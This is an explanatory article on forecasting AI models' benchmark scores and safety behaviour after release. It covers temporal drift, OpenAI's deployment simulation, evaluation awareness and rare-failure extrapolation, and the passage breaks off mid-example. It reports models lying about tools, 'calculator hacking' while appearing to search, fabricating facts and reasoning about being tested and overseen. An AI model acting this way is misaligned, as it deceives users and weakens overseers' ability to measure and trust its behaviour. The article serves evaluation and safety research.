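The study used 12 dated datasets, each spanning 7 to 21 years. The tasks include answering questions about news, classifying patents, matching legal citations and rating the severity of software flaws. Thomas and colleagues ran 13 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, then ran six of them again with step-by-step "thinking" switched on, for a total of 19 model setups. The models never changed, so any trend in a model's scores comes from the items and their labels.

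They also tested two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, on two of the datasets. Both models did better on recent items than on old ones in StreamingQA, which asks about news articles from 2007 to 2020, but worse on recent items in SCIDOCA, where a model must identify the paper a masked citation refers to. SCIDOCA offers every paper cited in an article as a candidate, so longer reference lists alone would make the task harder. On both datasets, the older the score used as a prediction, the larger the error.

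Changes in the text itself probably contribute. Thomas and colleagues trained small language models, each on one year of web text, and tested them on other years. The models did best on years close to their own. Their performance fell more on later text than on earlier text, and deployment always involves later text.

### From the long average to the latest score

A forecaster here is a rule that predicts a model's next score from its past scores. The historical mean weights all past periods equally, roughly as a benchmark does when it combines items from many years into one score. Persistence uses only the latest period. Nau's *Notes on forecasting with moving averages* describes these two as the extremes of forecasting from a series' own history.

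Simple exponential smoothing lies between them. As Gerbing, in *Exponential Smoothing Forecasting*, explains, it corrects each forecast by part of its latest error:

new forecast = old forecast + α · (latest score − old forecast)

If the old forecast was 82%, the latest score is 80% and α is 0.5, the new forecast is 81%. The weight on each past score halves with every period. An α of 1 gives persistence, and a small α gives something close to a long average. (This α has nothing to do with the subpopulation size.)

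Chronos-2 is a neural network pretrained to forecast time series. *Chronos-2* (2026) presents it as a single model that infers how a new series behaves from that series' history alone, without being fitted to each dataset.

### Old data and noisy data

Suppose a test has 400 items from each of the last five years, and accuracy is near 80%. Averaging more years reduces sampling error but brings in older, less relevant scores. If accuracy changes by d points a year, the mean of the last k years has an expected squared error for next year's true accuracy of

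[d · (k + 1) / 2]² + (sampling variance of one year's score) / k

One year's score has a standard error of 2 points. The table gives the root mean square error in points. It also includes a straight line fitted to all five years and extended by one year.

| Fall in accuracy per year | Latest year | Last two years | All five years | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 2.8 | 3.3 | 6.1 | **2.1** |
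| 1 point | 2.2 | **2.1** | 3.1 | **2.1** |
| 0.3 points | 2.0 | 1.5 | **1.3** | 2.1 |

Pooling all five years of scores predicts the target better than the latest year alone when accuracy changes by less than about 0.6 points a year. If accuracy falls by 0.3 points a year, old scores are still nearly right, and having five times as much data matters more than their small error. At 2 points a year, the five-year mean is 6 points too high, because it reflects accuracy in the middle year, three years before the target.

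That threshold depends on the size of the test. With 10,000 items a year, as in the study's three PubMed datasets of medical abstracts, it falls to about 0.13 points, so the latest year is nearly always the better choice of the two. The straight line does well in this example only because the decline is linear.

### How large the errors were

For each target period, Thomas and colleagues gave the forecasters only earlier scores and required at least five years or twelve months of history. They left two datasets out of the monthly analysis because the dates were too sparse or too hard to recover. They separately analysed LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, using published results for 28 models. The table gives the mean absolute error in percentage points.

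| Forecaster | 12 datasets, yearly | 10 datasets, monthly | LiveCodeBench, monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical mean | 3.08 | 2.16 | 15.49 |
| Straight line | 2.76 | 1.53 | 8.54 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.09 | 1.37 | 9.07 |
| Persistence | 2.00 | 1.74 | **8.51** |
| Chronos-2 | **1.94** | **1.34** | 8.84 |

Persistence had 35% less error than the historical mean on yearly data, 20% less on monthly data and 45% less on LiveCodeBench. No method beat persistence by much on yearly data, where Chronos-2 was only 0.06 points better. The straight line was clearly worse than persistence, which suggests that past yearly trends often bent or stopped.

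On monthly data, every method that drew flexibly on more than one month beat persistence, probably because single-month scores are noisy. The PubMed datasets have about 750 usable items a month, so a yes-or-no score near 80% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, while the true accuracy may barely change from month to month.

LiveCodeBench has only about 44 problems a month. For a model with 50% accuracy, two monthly scores would differ by about 8.5 points on average by chance alone, so much of the remaining error of the persistence forecast may be noise that no forecaster could remove.

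The historical mean is a weak baseline because it can give a score from 15 years ago the same weight as last year's. Thomas and colleagues didn't test a plain mean of the last two or three years, which many evaluators would try first. The 19 models also answered the same questions, so their errors are far from independent, and the results depend mostly on how 12 datasets happened to change. But the advantage of recent scores is large, and it remained in several checks on LiveCodeBench, including giving each family of related models equal weight and leaving out one month at a time.

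### Predicting the level and predicting the winner

A buyer choosing between models needs to know their order in the next period, and a forecast can get the order right while predicting the scores poorly, or the reverse. Suppose model A will score 80% next month and model B 78%. A forecast of 75% for A and 73% for B is off by 5 points for each model but ranks them correctly, while a forecast of 78.5% and 79.5% is off by only 1.5 points for each but ranks B first.

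On yearly data, recent scores helped with both tasks. Thomas and colleagues gave each forecaster every possible shortlist of the 19 models and recorded how often it picked the model that turned out best. Persistence and Chronos-2 picked the best model more often than the historical mean did. They also made about half as many choices that gave up more than 2 points of accuracy.

The historical mean performed worst on WildTime-arXiv, where a model predicts a paper's subject category from its title. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had the highest historical mean for all 11 target years, but Qwen3-32B with thinking was the best model in 10 of them. Llama had led on the older papers, and the average included enough of those years to keep it ahead. Rankings held on a new test set in the ImageNet retest, but they can still change over a longer period.

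On monthly data, persistence picked the best model less often than the historical mean did and made more costly mistakes, even though its forecasts were 20% more accurate. To find out why, Thomas and colleagues split each forecast error into two parts:

error for one model = average error across all 19 models + remainder

If next month's items are unusually hard, every forecast will be too high by a similar amount. This shared error raises the mean absolute error but doesn't change the order of the models, so only the remaining error matters for choosing between them. The table shows how much each method reduced error relative to the historical mean, with and without the shared error.

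| | Yearly, full error | Yearly, remainder | Monthly, full error | Monthly, remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 35.1% | **25.5%** | 19.8% | 3.3% |
| Chronos-2 | **37.1%** | 23.0% | **38.2%** | **23.3%** |

Nearly all of persistence's monthly advantage was in the shared part. Chronos-2 kept a substantial advantage in the remainder, and it improved monthly selection. The split doesn't fully explain why persistence did worse than the historical mean, since 3.3% is still an improvement, though a small one. Another likely reason is that the top scorer in a single noisy month is often a model that was lucky.

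How quickly a score becomes useless for selection depends on the subject. In another experiment, Thomas and colleagues trained pairs of models, one on all past web text and one on only the last five years, and asked which would better predict next year's text. Choosing by the latest yearly evaluation gave the right answer in 97% of cases. With evaluations five years old, that figure fell to 51% for general web text, no better than chance, but hardly changed for medical abstracts or scientific papers.

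### Letting the data choose the window

The best number of periods to pool depends on how fast accuracy is changing, which evaluators rarely know. Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, estimate it from the scores. For each window of the k latest periods, they compute the mean and two further quantities:

noise(k) = (standard deviation of the results) · √[2 · log(2/δ) / (number of items)]

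change(k) = the largest value of |mean(k) − mean(i)| − noise(k) − noise(i) over all shorter windows i, or zero if that is negative

The rule picks the window with the smallest sum of the two. It therefore treats a difference between a long and a short window as real change only when the difference is too large to come from noise alone. δ sets how cautious the rule is, and the experiments used δ = 0.1.

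Suppose a model scored 90% for three years and then 80% for two, with 4,000 items a year.

| Years pooled | Mean | Noise | Change | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 80.0% | 1.1 | 0 | **1.1** |
| 3 | 83.3% | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 85.0% | 0.7 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 86.0% | 0.6 | 4.3 | 4.9 |

The rule uses exactly the two years since the drop. It works less well when scores decline slowly. If the scores were 88, 86, 84, 82 and 80%, it would pool the last three years and give 82%. With only 400 items a year, it would pool all five and give 84%, because the decline would be too small to distinguish from noise.

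Han and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the error is at most three times the smallest sum of true change and noise that any window could achieve. The proof includes a small extra noise term that the experiments left out. This bound rules out very bad windows but doesn't guarantee the best one, and their two tests on real data show the same thing. In both, they used the windows to choose among candidate models. One test estimated the weekly share of machine-learning papers that mention deep learning, which drifted slowly, and the other predicted the prices of flats in Dubai, which moved abruptly. The table gives the squared errors, on a different scale for each row.

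| | Adaptive | 1 period | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-learning share (weeks) | 2.4 | 6.7 | 4.5 | 2.4 | **1.7** | 1.9 |
| Dubai prices (months) | 0.071 | 0.071 | **0.069** | 0.071 | 0.091 | 0.095 |

A fixed window was slightly better each time, but the best window varied, and the one that worked best on the papers did badly on the flats.

To compare two models, Han and colleagues apply the rule to the difference between the models' losses on each item. If harder items raise both models' losses equally, the difference stays the same and the rule can pool many periods, even while each model's score is changing quickly. The right window for ranking the models can therefore be much longer than the one for estimating either model's score.

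The method estimates performance in the current period, for which it already has some labels. Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2025) extend it to a future period in *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*. They predicted the returns of 17 US industry portfolios from 1990 to 2016, using the data to choose both the type of model and how much history to train it on. Their R², the share of squared returns that the forecasts explain, was 0.049, which is 14% higher than for the best fixed window. In the 1990 recession, the method's R² was 0.027, against 0.009 for the shortest fixed window and negative values for the longer ones. In the 2008 crisis, its lead was negligible (0.041 against 0.039).

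### When the pattern breaks

All these methods assume that the past pattern of change continues. The historical mean assumes no lasting change, persistence assumes the next change will be small, and a trend line assumes the slope will stay the same. An adaptive window can shorten after a break, but only once scores from after the break have arrived. The dated items also have to resemble deployment in everything except their date. A forecast for next year's patents is useful to a patent office, but of little use for a chatbot.

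The pattern can change at a model's training cutoff, the date at which its training data end. Four of the 12 datasets end in 2022 or earlier, before the release of any of the models, so the "future" scores in those tests concern events that may be covered in the models' training data. The rise on StreamingQA may partly reflect richer training data about recent years, in which case it could reverse after the cutoff. On LiveCodeBench, Thomas and colleagues repeated the comparison using only problems from after each model's cutoff. Persistence still beat the historical mean, by 39% instead of 45%.

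A drop in scores at a model's training cutoff is hard to interpret. *LiveCodeBench* (2024) found that a DeepSeek coding model did much worse on problems published after August 2023, just before the model's release, and suggested that the earlier problems may have been in its training data. GPT-4o's scores also dropped after its cutoff. These drops were mainly on problems from one website, LeetCode. But when *Test of Time* (2025) used another model to reword the problems without changing their solutions, GPT-4o and GPT-4 no longer showed a clear drop. A trend can therefore depend on how the problems are worded as well as when they were published.

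*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that scores alone can't distinguish memorised answers from legitimate knowledge that fades with distance from the training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie asked five leading models to forecast events that were all resolved after the models' cutoffs, so the models could not have memorised the outcomes. Four still did significantly better on the earlier events. Telling the two explanations apart requires outside information, such as results from a comparable model whose training ended before the events in question.

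The labels can change too. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) checked five older question sets and found that between 24% and 64% of their time-sensitive items had outdated answers by July 2025. A model that gives the current answer to such a question wrongly loses a point.

In one of the PubMed datasets, models predict the subject terms that the US National Library of Medicine (NLM) assigns to each paper. According to *MEDLINE Indexing Update* (Sticco, 2024), NLM automated all of this indexing in 2022 and planned to replace the algorithm in 2024. NLM reports that the new algorithm raised the F1 score for one group of routine terms from 62% to 87%, and that people still review about a third of the automated records. A language model's score could therefore rise or fall suddenly in 2022 or 2024 because its answers match the terms assigned by the new indexing method more or less closely.

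Two other datasets come from the US National Vulnerability Database, which lists software flaws. NIST, which runs the database, used to try to analyse every entry but now sets priorities by risk. SecurityWeek reports that NIST will also stop adding its own severity score when the organisation that submitted the flaw has supplied one. Thomas and colleagues preferred the database's own severity scores as labels, and their data end in 2025, so a forecast from that series would apply the old labelling practice to a period with a different one. Evaluators who know about such a change can relabel a sample of old items in the new way and measure how much the scores change before they continue the series.

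## Replaying real conversations: OpenAI's deployment simulation

A new model has no past scores to forecast from, but its developer may have many recent conversations with the model it will replace. In a method called deployment simulation, OpenAI samples these conversations, has the new model write the next reply in each, and counts how often it misbehaves. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and compares its forecasts with the rates OpenAI measured after release.

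### From old conversations to a forecast

The estimand is the share of replies in deployment that show a particular misbehaviour, such as hate speech or an invented search result. The procedure has six steps:

1. Remove identifying details from recent conversations with the old model, and sample user messages from them uniformly.
2. Keep each conversation up to the sampled message and delete everything after it.
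3. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close to real use as possible.
4. Search the replies automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour, add any to the list, and then freeze the grading instructions.
5. Grade every reply for every misbehaviour on the list. The share of replies with each one is the forecast.
6. After release, grade a sample of real replies with the same instructions and compare the rates.

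The estimator is a plain mean. With uniform sampling, each type of request makes up the same share of the test as it does of current use, so evaluators don't need importance weights or a list of request types.

The replay keeps the user's messages, the old model's earlier replies and the grading the same, and the new model writes only the next reply. In real use, the new model would have written the earlier replies too, and users would have reacted to them. The team simulated single replies because simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates in preliminary experiments. The method also assumes that the mix of conversations stays the same after release, and that tools such as web search work the same way in the replay and in real use.

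### Four deployments and 20 behaviours

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They came from deployments of the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. The team tracked 11 kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and 9 kinds of behaviour related to misalignment, such as lying about tools.

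The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts in March 2026 and revised them in April to make the simulation more realistic. The model was already public by then, but nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes, which came from about 700,000 conversations in the second and third weeks after release.

The team left out users who don't let OpenAI train on their data, temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from other companies' software. The results therefore provide little evidence about misbehaviour in those settings.

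GPT-5 Thinking graded both the simulated and the real replies, so a close match between the forecast and measured rates doesn't show that either is correct. Suppose 40 in 100,000 replies contain hate speech but the grader misses half of them. A perfect simulation would forecast 20, the measured rate after release would also be 20, and the forecast would appear to have no error.

### Predicting the direction of change

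OpenAI's usual safety tests include a set called Challenging Prompts, built from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. OpenAI notes in its system card for GPT-5.6 that the error rates on these prompts don't represent average traffic. The rates could still show whether a new model is better or worse than the last.

Across the three changes of model, the real rate of some disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were on extremism, where every model had a failure rate of zero on the test, so it predicted no direction. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging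 Prompts in 16.

The simulation is therefore probably better at predicting direction, but the gap between 92% and 54% is larger than its advantage in judging models on failures that both methods can detect. Its advantage on extremism is still useful, because a test on which every model gets a perfect score can't detect a rise in failures.

Challenging Prompts predicted exact rates less accurately than the simulation, which came closer in 6 of 9 categories. For each category, the team fitted a curve relating earlier models' scores on Challenging Prompts to their real rates, using only three models. For help with non-violent crimes, GPT-5.4 had no failures on Challenging Prompts, and the curve predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000 replies. The simulation predicted 12.0, and the real rate was 11.4.

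### Two ways to score a forecast

For most comparisons, Williams and colleagues use the symmetric multiplicative error, which is the larger rate divided by the smaller:

error = max(forecast / real rate, real rate / forecast)

If the real rate is 15 per 100,000, forecasts of 10 and 22.5 are both off by a factor of 1.5. The team adds half a case to each count to avoid dividing by zero.

OpenAI's post about the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median error of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while appearing to search the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

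The published rates for GPT-5.4 give the simulation a median error of about 1.5, and assuming no change from GPT-5.2 gives about the same error. Many of the two models' rates were close, so the simulation's median error is less impressive than it sounds.

The team had registered a different score for comparing the simulation with this no-change forecast. The negative log-likelihood measures how surprising the real count is if the forecast is right. With K cases in N replies and a forecast rate of p, the score per reply is

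−[K · ln p + (N − K) · ln(1 − p)] / N

and lower is better. For rare behaviours, a wrong forecast scores worse than a perfect one by approximately

real rate · (f − 1 − ln f), where f = forecast / real rate

If the forecast is half the real rate, the bracket equals 0.19. Over 100,000 replies, the penalty is about 58 for a behaviour that occurs 300 times but only 0.6 for one that occurs 3 times, even though both forecasts are off by a factor of 2. The likelihood score therefore depends mostly on common behaviours, even if a rare one is more serious.

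The table shows five of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4. Rates and penalties are per 100,000 replies, and a negative difference in penalty favours the simulation.

| Behaviour | Real rate | Simulation | No change | Error, simulation | Error, no change | Difference in penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.9 | **3.5** | 5.1 | −1 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 17.9 | **1.6** | 2.2 | −6 |
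| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 21 | **3.2** | +57 |
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | 65.0 | **1.0** | 3.2 | −97 |
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | 267.7 | 2.5 | **1.2** | +100 |
| All 20 categories | | | | | | +65 |

On the registered score, the simulation did not beat the no-change forecast (p = 0.66). Without the fabricated facts category, the simulation would have had a total 35 lower than the no-change forecast's.

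In an earlier version of the result, the team had recorded GPT-5.2's rate for the same category, fabricated facts, as 74 instead of 267.7. This mistake made the no-change forecast look much worse than it was. With the mistake, the April forecasts had a p-value of 0.20.

The simulation compares better with the no-change forecast when only large changes are counted. It had the smaller multiplicative error in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Under the likelihood score, its total penalty was also 63 lower than the no-change forecast's in the first group and 128 higher in the second. The choice of categories therefore affects the result at least as much as the scoring rule does.

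Developers most need to know about large changes. But these 11 categories are defined as the ones that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, so the no-change forecast is off by at least that much in all of them. Nobody knows before release which categories will change that much. The 8 wins are evidence that the simulation can detect changes, but they don't show that its forecasts are more accurate overall.

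A developer could combine the two forecasts by multiplying the old model's real rate by the proportional change in the simulated rate. For hate, the simulated rate rose from 14.3 for GPT-5.2 to 25.1 for GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.2's real rate was 17.8. The combined forecast is 17.8 × 25.1 / 14.3, or 31.2, which is closer to the real 39.0 than either forecast alone. Over the nine content categories with the necessary figures, the geometric mean error would be about 1.4 for the combination, 1.5 for the simulation and 1.6 for no change. The combination probably helps because any distortion that affects both simulated rates equally cancels out. The method would need testing on future releases, since this calculation uses outcomes that are already known.

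### Environment error and prompt-mix error

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated conditions differ from real ones, or because people send the new model a different mix of prompts. After release, Williams and colleagues separated the two by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4:

- Environment error compares this replay with GPT-5.4's real rate. The model and prompts are the same, so apart from chance, any difference comes from the simulated conditions.
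- Prompt-mix error compares this replay with the original one, in which GPT-5.4 answered GPT-5.2's prompts. The model and simulated conditions are the same, but the prompts differ.

Suppose the real rate is 20 per 100,000, the new model's replayed conversations give 10, and the old model's give 15. The environment error is 2 and the prompt-mix error is 1.5. The full error is only 1.33 because the two errors partly cancel.

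The largest misses came mostly from environment error. With a perfect environment, the prompt mix would have caused an error of at most a factor of about 2.5, so the environment accounted for a factor of at least 8 in the calculator hacking miss. The team suspects the main cause was generating the simulated replies with different software from the live service, which it says it has since fixed. Calculator hacking depends on how the model uses a tool, so different software could plausibly change its rate.

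The small prompt-mix error is encouraging for OpenAI, since engineers can improve a simulation but can't control what users ask. However, it was measured only for the change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, two similar models released about three months apart. The LENS study found that user prompts drift over longer periods. Misbehaviour rates also varied from week to week while the model stayed the same, and using only the most recent prompts seemed to reduce the error.

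### Simulated tools for coding agents

Replaying a coding agent's work is harder, because the agent may read files, run programs and send network requests hundreds of times in one task. The original files may have changed since, and giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

To solve this, OpenAI has a second language model supply the tools' responses. The team tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The second model could consult the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services.

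To test realism, a judge model saw one real and one simulated continuation of each task and had to pick the real one. When the simulation lacked the extra information, the judge picked the wrong one in 11.6% of cases. When the simulation had all of it, the judge was wrong in 49.5% of cases, close to the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-5.4 both supplied the simulated tool responses and served as the judge, so it may have missed errors that a different model would notice. Replaying GPT-5.4's own coding tasks gave misbehaviour rates close to the real ones, which is better evidence of realism.

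OpenAI replayed conversations before releasing GPT-5.5 and has since applied the method to its strongest models. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, by Futurum Group, reports that in a simulation of over 54,000 internal Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many serious misalignment warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol.

### WildChat as a public substitute

In *GPT-5.6*, a review of that model's system card, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's move from challenging prompts towards real traffic. But no outside group appears to have replicated the forecasts, and only OpenAI has the private conversations needed to check them. Outsiders can replay WildChat, the public collection of conversations used in the LENS study, although it dates from 2023 and 2024.

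Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of three models. The average error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. When two models differed in how often they misbehaved, the WildChat results correctly showed which was better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An auditor could use WildChat to tell common failures from rare ones, but not to choose between two similar models.

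In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the comparison to five models. They found that 95% of the estimates from WildChat were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, which is a wide margin for a safety decision.

WildChat did worst on behaviours related to tools and longer tasks, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished work. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. But they also give an average error of only 3.6 for all the misalignment categories, most of which are in this group. They probably calculated the two figures differently, and a few very large errors may account for the 37. WildChat's weakness here isn't surprising, since about 67% of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages and 3% contained only a greeting.

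Outside auditors also usually can't see a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering. Hiding this reasoning from the grader modestly raised the average error for misalignment categories, from 3.6 to 4.0. The error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, because the grader has to know what the model was unsure about.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare companies, replaying 10,000 prompts with 15 models from four companies. GPT-5.4 judged whether each reply was misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing alignment in invented scenarios, and the two methods ranked them almost identically. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that both methods may mostly measure ordinary faults, such as poor handling of uncertainty. GPT-5.4 and the second judge they tried are both from OpenAI, so they could also favour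 OpenAI's models.

### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. OpenAI researchers wrote in March 2026 that it had already influenced the results of some alignment tests. If the model behaves better when it notices a test, it replies differently to the same kind of request in the test than in deployment. If an evaluator has recorded only the topic and difficulty of each request, this is a conditional shift, and reweighting by either doesn't remove it.

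Weighting prompts by whether the model thinks they are tests would hardly help. Suppose a model judges 99% of test prompts and 5% of real prompts to be tests. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the 10 it didn't judge to be tests would each get a weight of 95, and the effective sample size would be about 11. If it judged every test prompt to be a test, there would be no prompts of the other kind to weight, so no weights could correct the result.

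Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation came from a test. They also searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment, and for metagaming, meaning any reasoning about how others oversee or grade it. The conventional tests included maths and coding benchmarks and alignment tests that give the model a chance to deceive or cheat.

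| Measure | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | Within 2.6 times the real rate | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasoning about oversight | 0.12% | Within 2.6 times the real rate | 0.84–76.0% |

The first row shows how easy the tests are to recognise, not how often the model was thinking about them. The classifier relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. The third row is more worrying because the model reasoned about oversight in 62 to 76% of alignment test cases. Its reasoning also suggested that this awareness affected its decisions more often in alignment tests than in replayed conversations.

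Replay reduces the problem because the prompts come from real users, but it doesn't remove every cue that a model is being tested. In a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one participant said that models sometimes mention being tested when a tool fails or a file has changed unexpectedly, including in real use. A replay with unrealistic tools could therefore make a model more or less suspicious than it would be in deployment.

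Another approach is to rewrite test prompts so that they look real. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues, 2025) did this with 371 role-playing prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote seven versions of each, and the team kept the one that a probe, a simple classifier applied to a language model's internal activity, rated most like real use. Across six models, the share of deceptive answers fell by an average of 25 percentage points, while the shares of honest answers and refusals each rose by about 13 points.

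The rewriting also changed the task. One original prompt told the model to play an employee who had missed a deadline and might shift the blame, then had the manager ask what went wrong. Claude Opus 4.1 gave a false excuse, as the role suggested. In the rewritten version, a user described the same situation and asked what to tell the manager, and Claude advised honesty. A model can reasonably lie in character and still give honest advice, so the change in its answers may have nothing to do with recognising a test. The probe still classified 74% of the rewritten prompts as test-like, so evaluation awareness is an even less convincing explanation for such a large effect.

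Xiong and colleagues' models were less deceptive on the realistic prompts, so the original test was too pessimistic on this dataset, even though the researchers call benchmark scores "optimistic upper bounds". An evaluator can't assume that awareness of being tested always makes a model look safer.

*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* (2026), a survey of the evidence, lists two remedies besides realistic tests: limiting what models learn about evaluations in training, and directly suppressing their awareness of being tested. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* (2026) tries suppression by adding a fixed vector to a model's internal activations during the test. This made the model act as if it were deployed, but the researchers had trained it to recognise tests by particular cues, so the method may work less well on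 a model that learned to recognise tests on its own.

The problem seems to be growing. Transformer, a publication about AI, reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra mentions being tested much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the outside evaluator Apollo Research doubted its own results for that reason. Astra also writes out less of its reasoning, so it could be aware of being tested more often than it mentions. Less written reasoning would also weaken deployment simulation, because some of its graders need to read the model's reasoning. Tomek Korbak, one of the researchers behind the method, said he was "deeply worried" by this trend.

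### New and rare misbehaviour

A replay can reveal misbehaviour that never occurred in the old conversations. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an automated search of the simulated replies would have caught it before release. It was the only new kind of misalignment they knew of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied, and it was fairly common, so the result is limited evidence that the search would catch other new kinds.

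For GPT-5.4, the team searched the real conversations after release and found no new kinds of misalignment. The sample was large enough to rule out, with 95% confidence, any new kind occurring in more than about 1 in 35,000 replies. A behaviour that common would appear 20 times on average in 700,000 replies. But the calculation assumes that the search finds every kind that appears at least 10 times and that there are no more than 10 new kinds.

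Replay is less informative about new uses. If a model comes with a new tool, or people start giving it much bigger tasks, the old conversations won't include requests of that kind. Williams and colleagues caution that their results don't show how well the method would work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 replies would contain one case on average, and 37% of such samples would contain none. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million, but a service with 100 million conversations a week would have about ten such failures every week.

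## Failures too rare for the test: forecasting from the tail

Suppose a model behaves safely in all of 1,000 test conversations. Its failure rate in the test is zero, but its rate in deployment may not be. If the true rate were 0.3%, a test of this size would still have a 5% chance of finding no failures. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. After n trials without a failure, the bound is about 3/n.

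A test of 1,000 uses can't reliably tell a very safe model from a riskier one. A model that fails once in a million uses has a 99.9% chance of completing the test without a failure, and one that fails once in 10,000 uses has a 90% chance. Over a million uses, the riskier model would fail about 100 times, while the safer one would fail about once on average and have a 63% chance of failing at least once.

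Measuring rare failures by enlarging the test takes many trials. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that measuring a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 1 in a million takes about 10 million. OpenAI's deployment simulation also relies on plain sampling, so it can't measure the rarest failures. Evaluators can instead measure how close each query came to causing a failure, and extrapolate.

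### A failure probability for each query

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same query can get a safe reply one time and a harmful reply the next. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore measure p(x), the probability that a reply to query x shows the unwanted behaviour. After one safe reply, p(x) could still be 10% or one in a billion, and these imply very different risks in deployment.

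They build three statistics on this probability:

- Worst-query risk is the highest p(x) among n queries.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries with a p(x) above some threshold, such as 50%.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when each of n queries gets one reply, or 1 − Π [1 − p(xᵢ)].

Two models with almost the same average failure rate can differ on all three. Suppose each receives 100,000 queries. Model A has the same small chance of failing on every query, while model B has a high chance of failing on just one.

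| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probabilities | 0.001% on every query | 90% on one query, 0 on the rest |
| Average | 0.001% | 0.0009% |
| Worst-query risk | 0.001% | 90% |
| Behaviour frequency (above 50%) | 0 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Aggregate risk | 63% | 90% |

Blocking one query would fix model B but not model A. A random test of 1,000 of these queries would miss model B's dangerous query 99% of the time.

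### Why the highest scores should follow a line

Q(n) is the failure probability that only one query in n exceeds. The riskiest of n queries will usually have a failure probability near Q(n), so Jones and colleagues use Q(n) as their forecast of worst-query risk. A test of 1,000 queries gives a good estimate of Q(100) and a rough one of Q(1,000), but no direct estimate of Q(100,000).

To extrapolate, they convert each probability into a score:

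ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p and has no upper or lower limit, so any forecast score converts back into a probability between 0 and 1.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima, gives a reason to expect a pattern in the highest scores. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws approaches one of three families of distributions after rescaling. In one of them, the Gumbel family, the chance that the maximum exceeds ψ is

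1 − exp(−exp(−(ψ − μ)/β))

where μ sets the location and β the spread. When ψ is large, the inner exponential is a small number ε, and 1 − exp(−ε) is approximately ε. The chance of exceeding ψ is then about exp(−(ψ − μ)/β), and its logarithm is a straight line in ψ. If the maximum follows a Gumbel distribution, the upper tail of the individual scores has the same shape, with a different μ. Setting the share of queries above ψ to 1/n gives

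ψ(n) = μ + β · log n

Each tenfold increase in queries therefore adds the same amount to the top score. Jones and colleagues fit this line by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend it to the number of queries in deployment.

Suppose a test of 1,000 queries gives a Q(100) of one in a million and a Q(1,000) of one in 10,000. A line through the two scores forecasts the rest:

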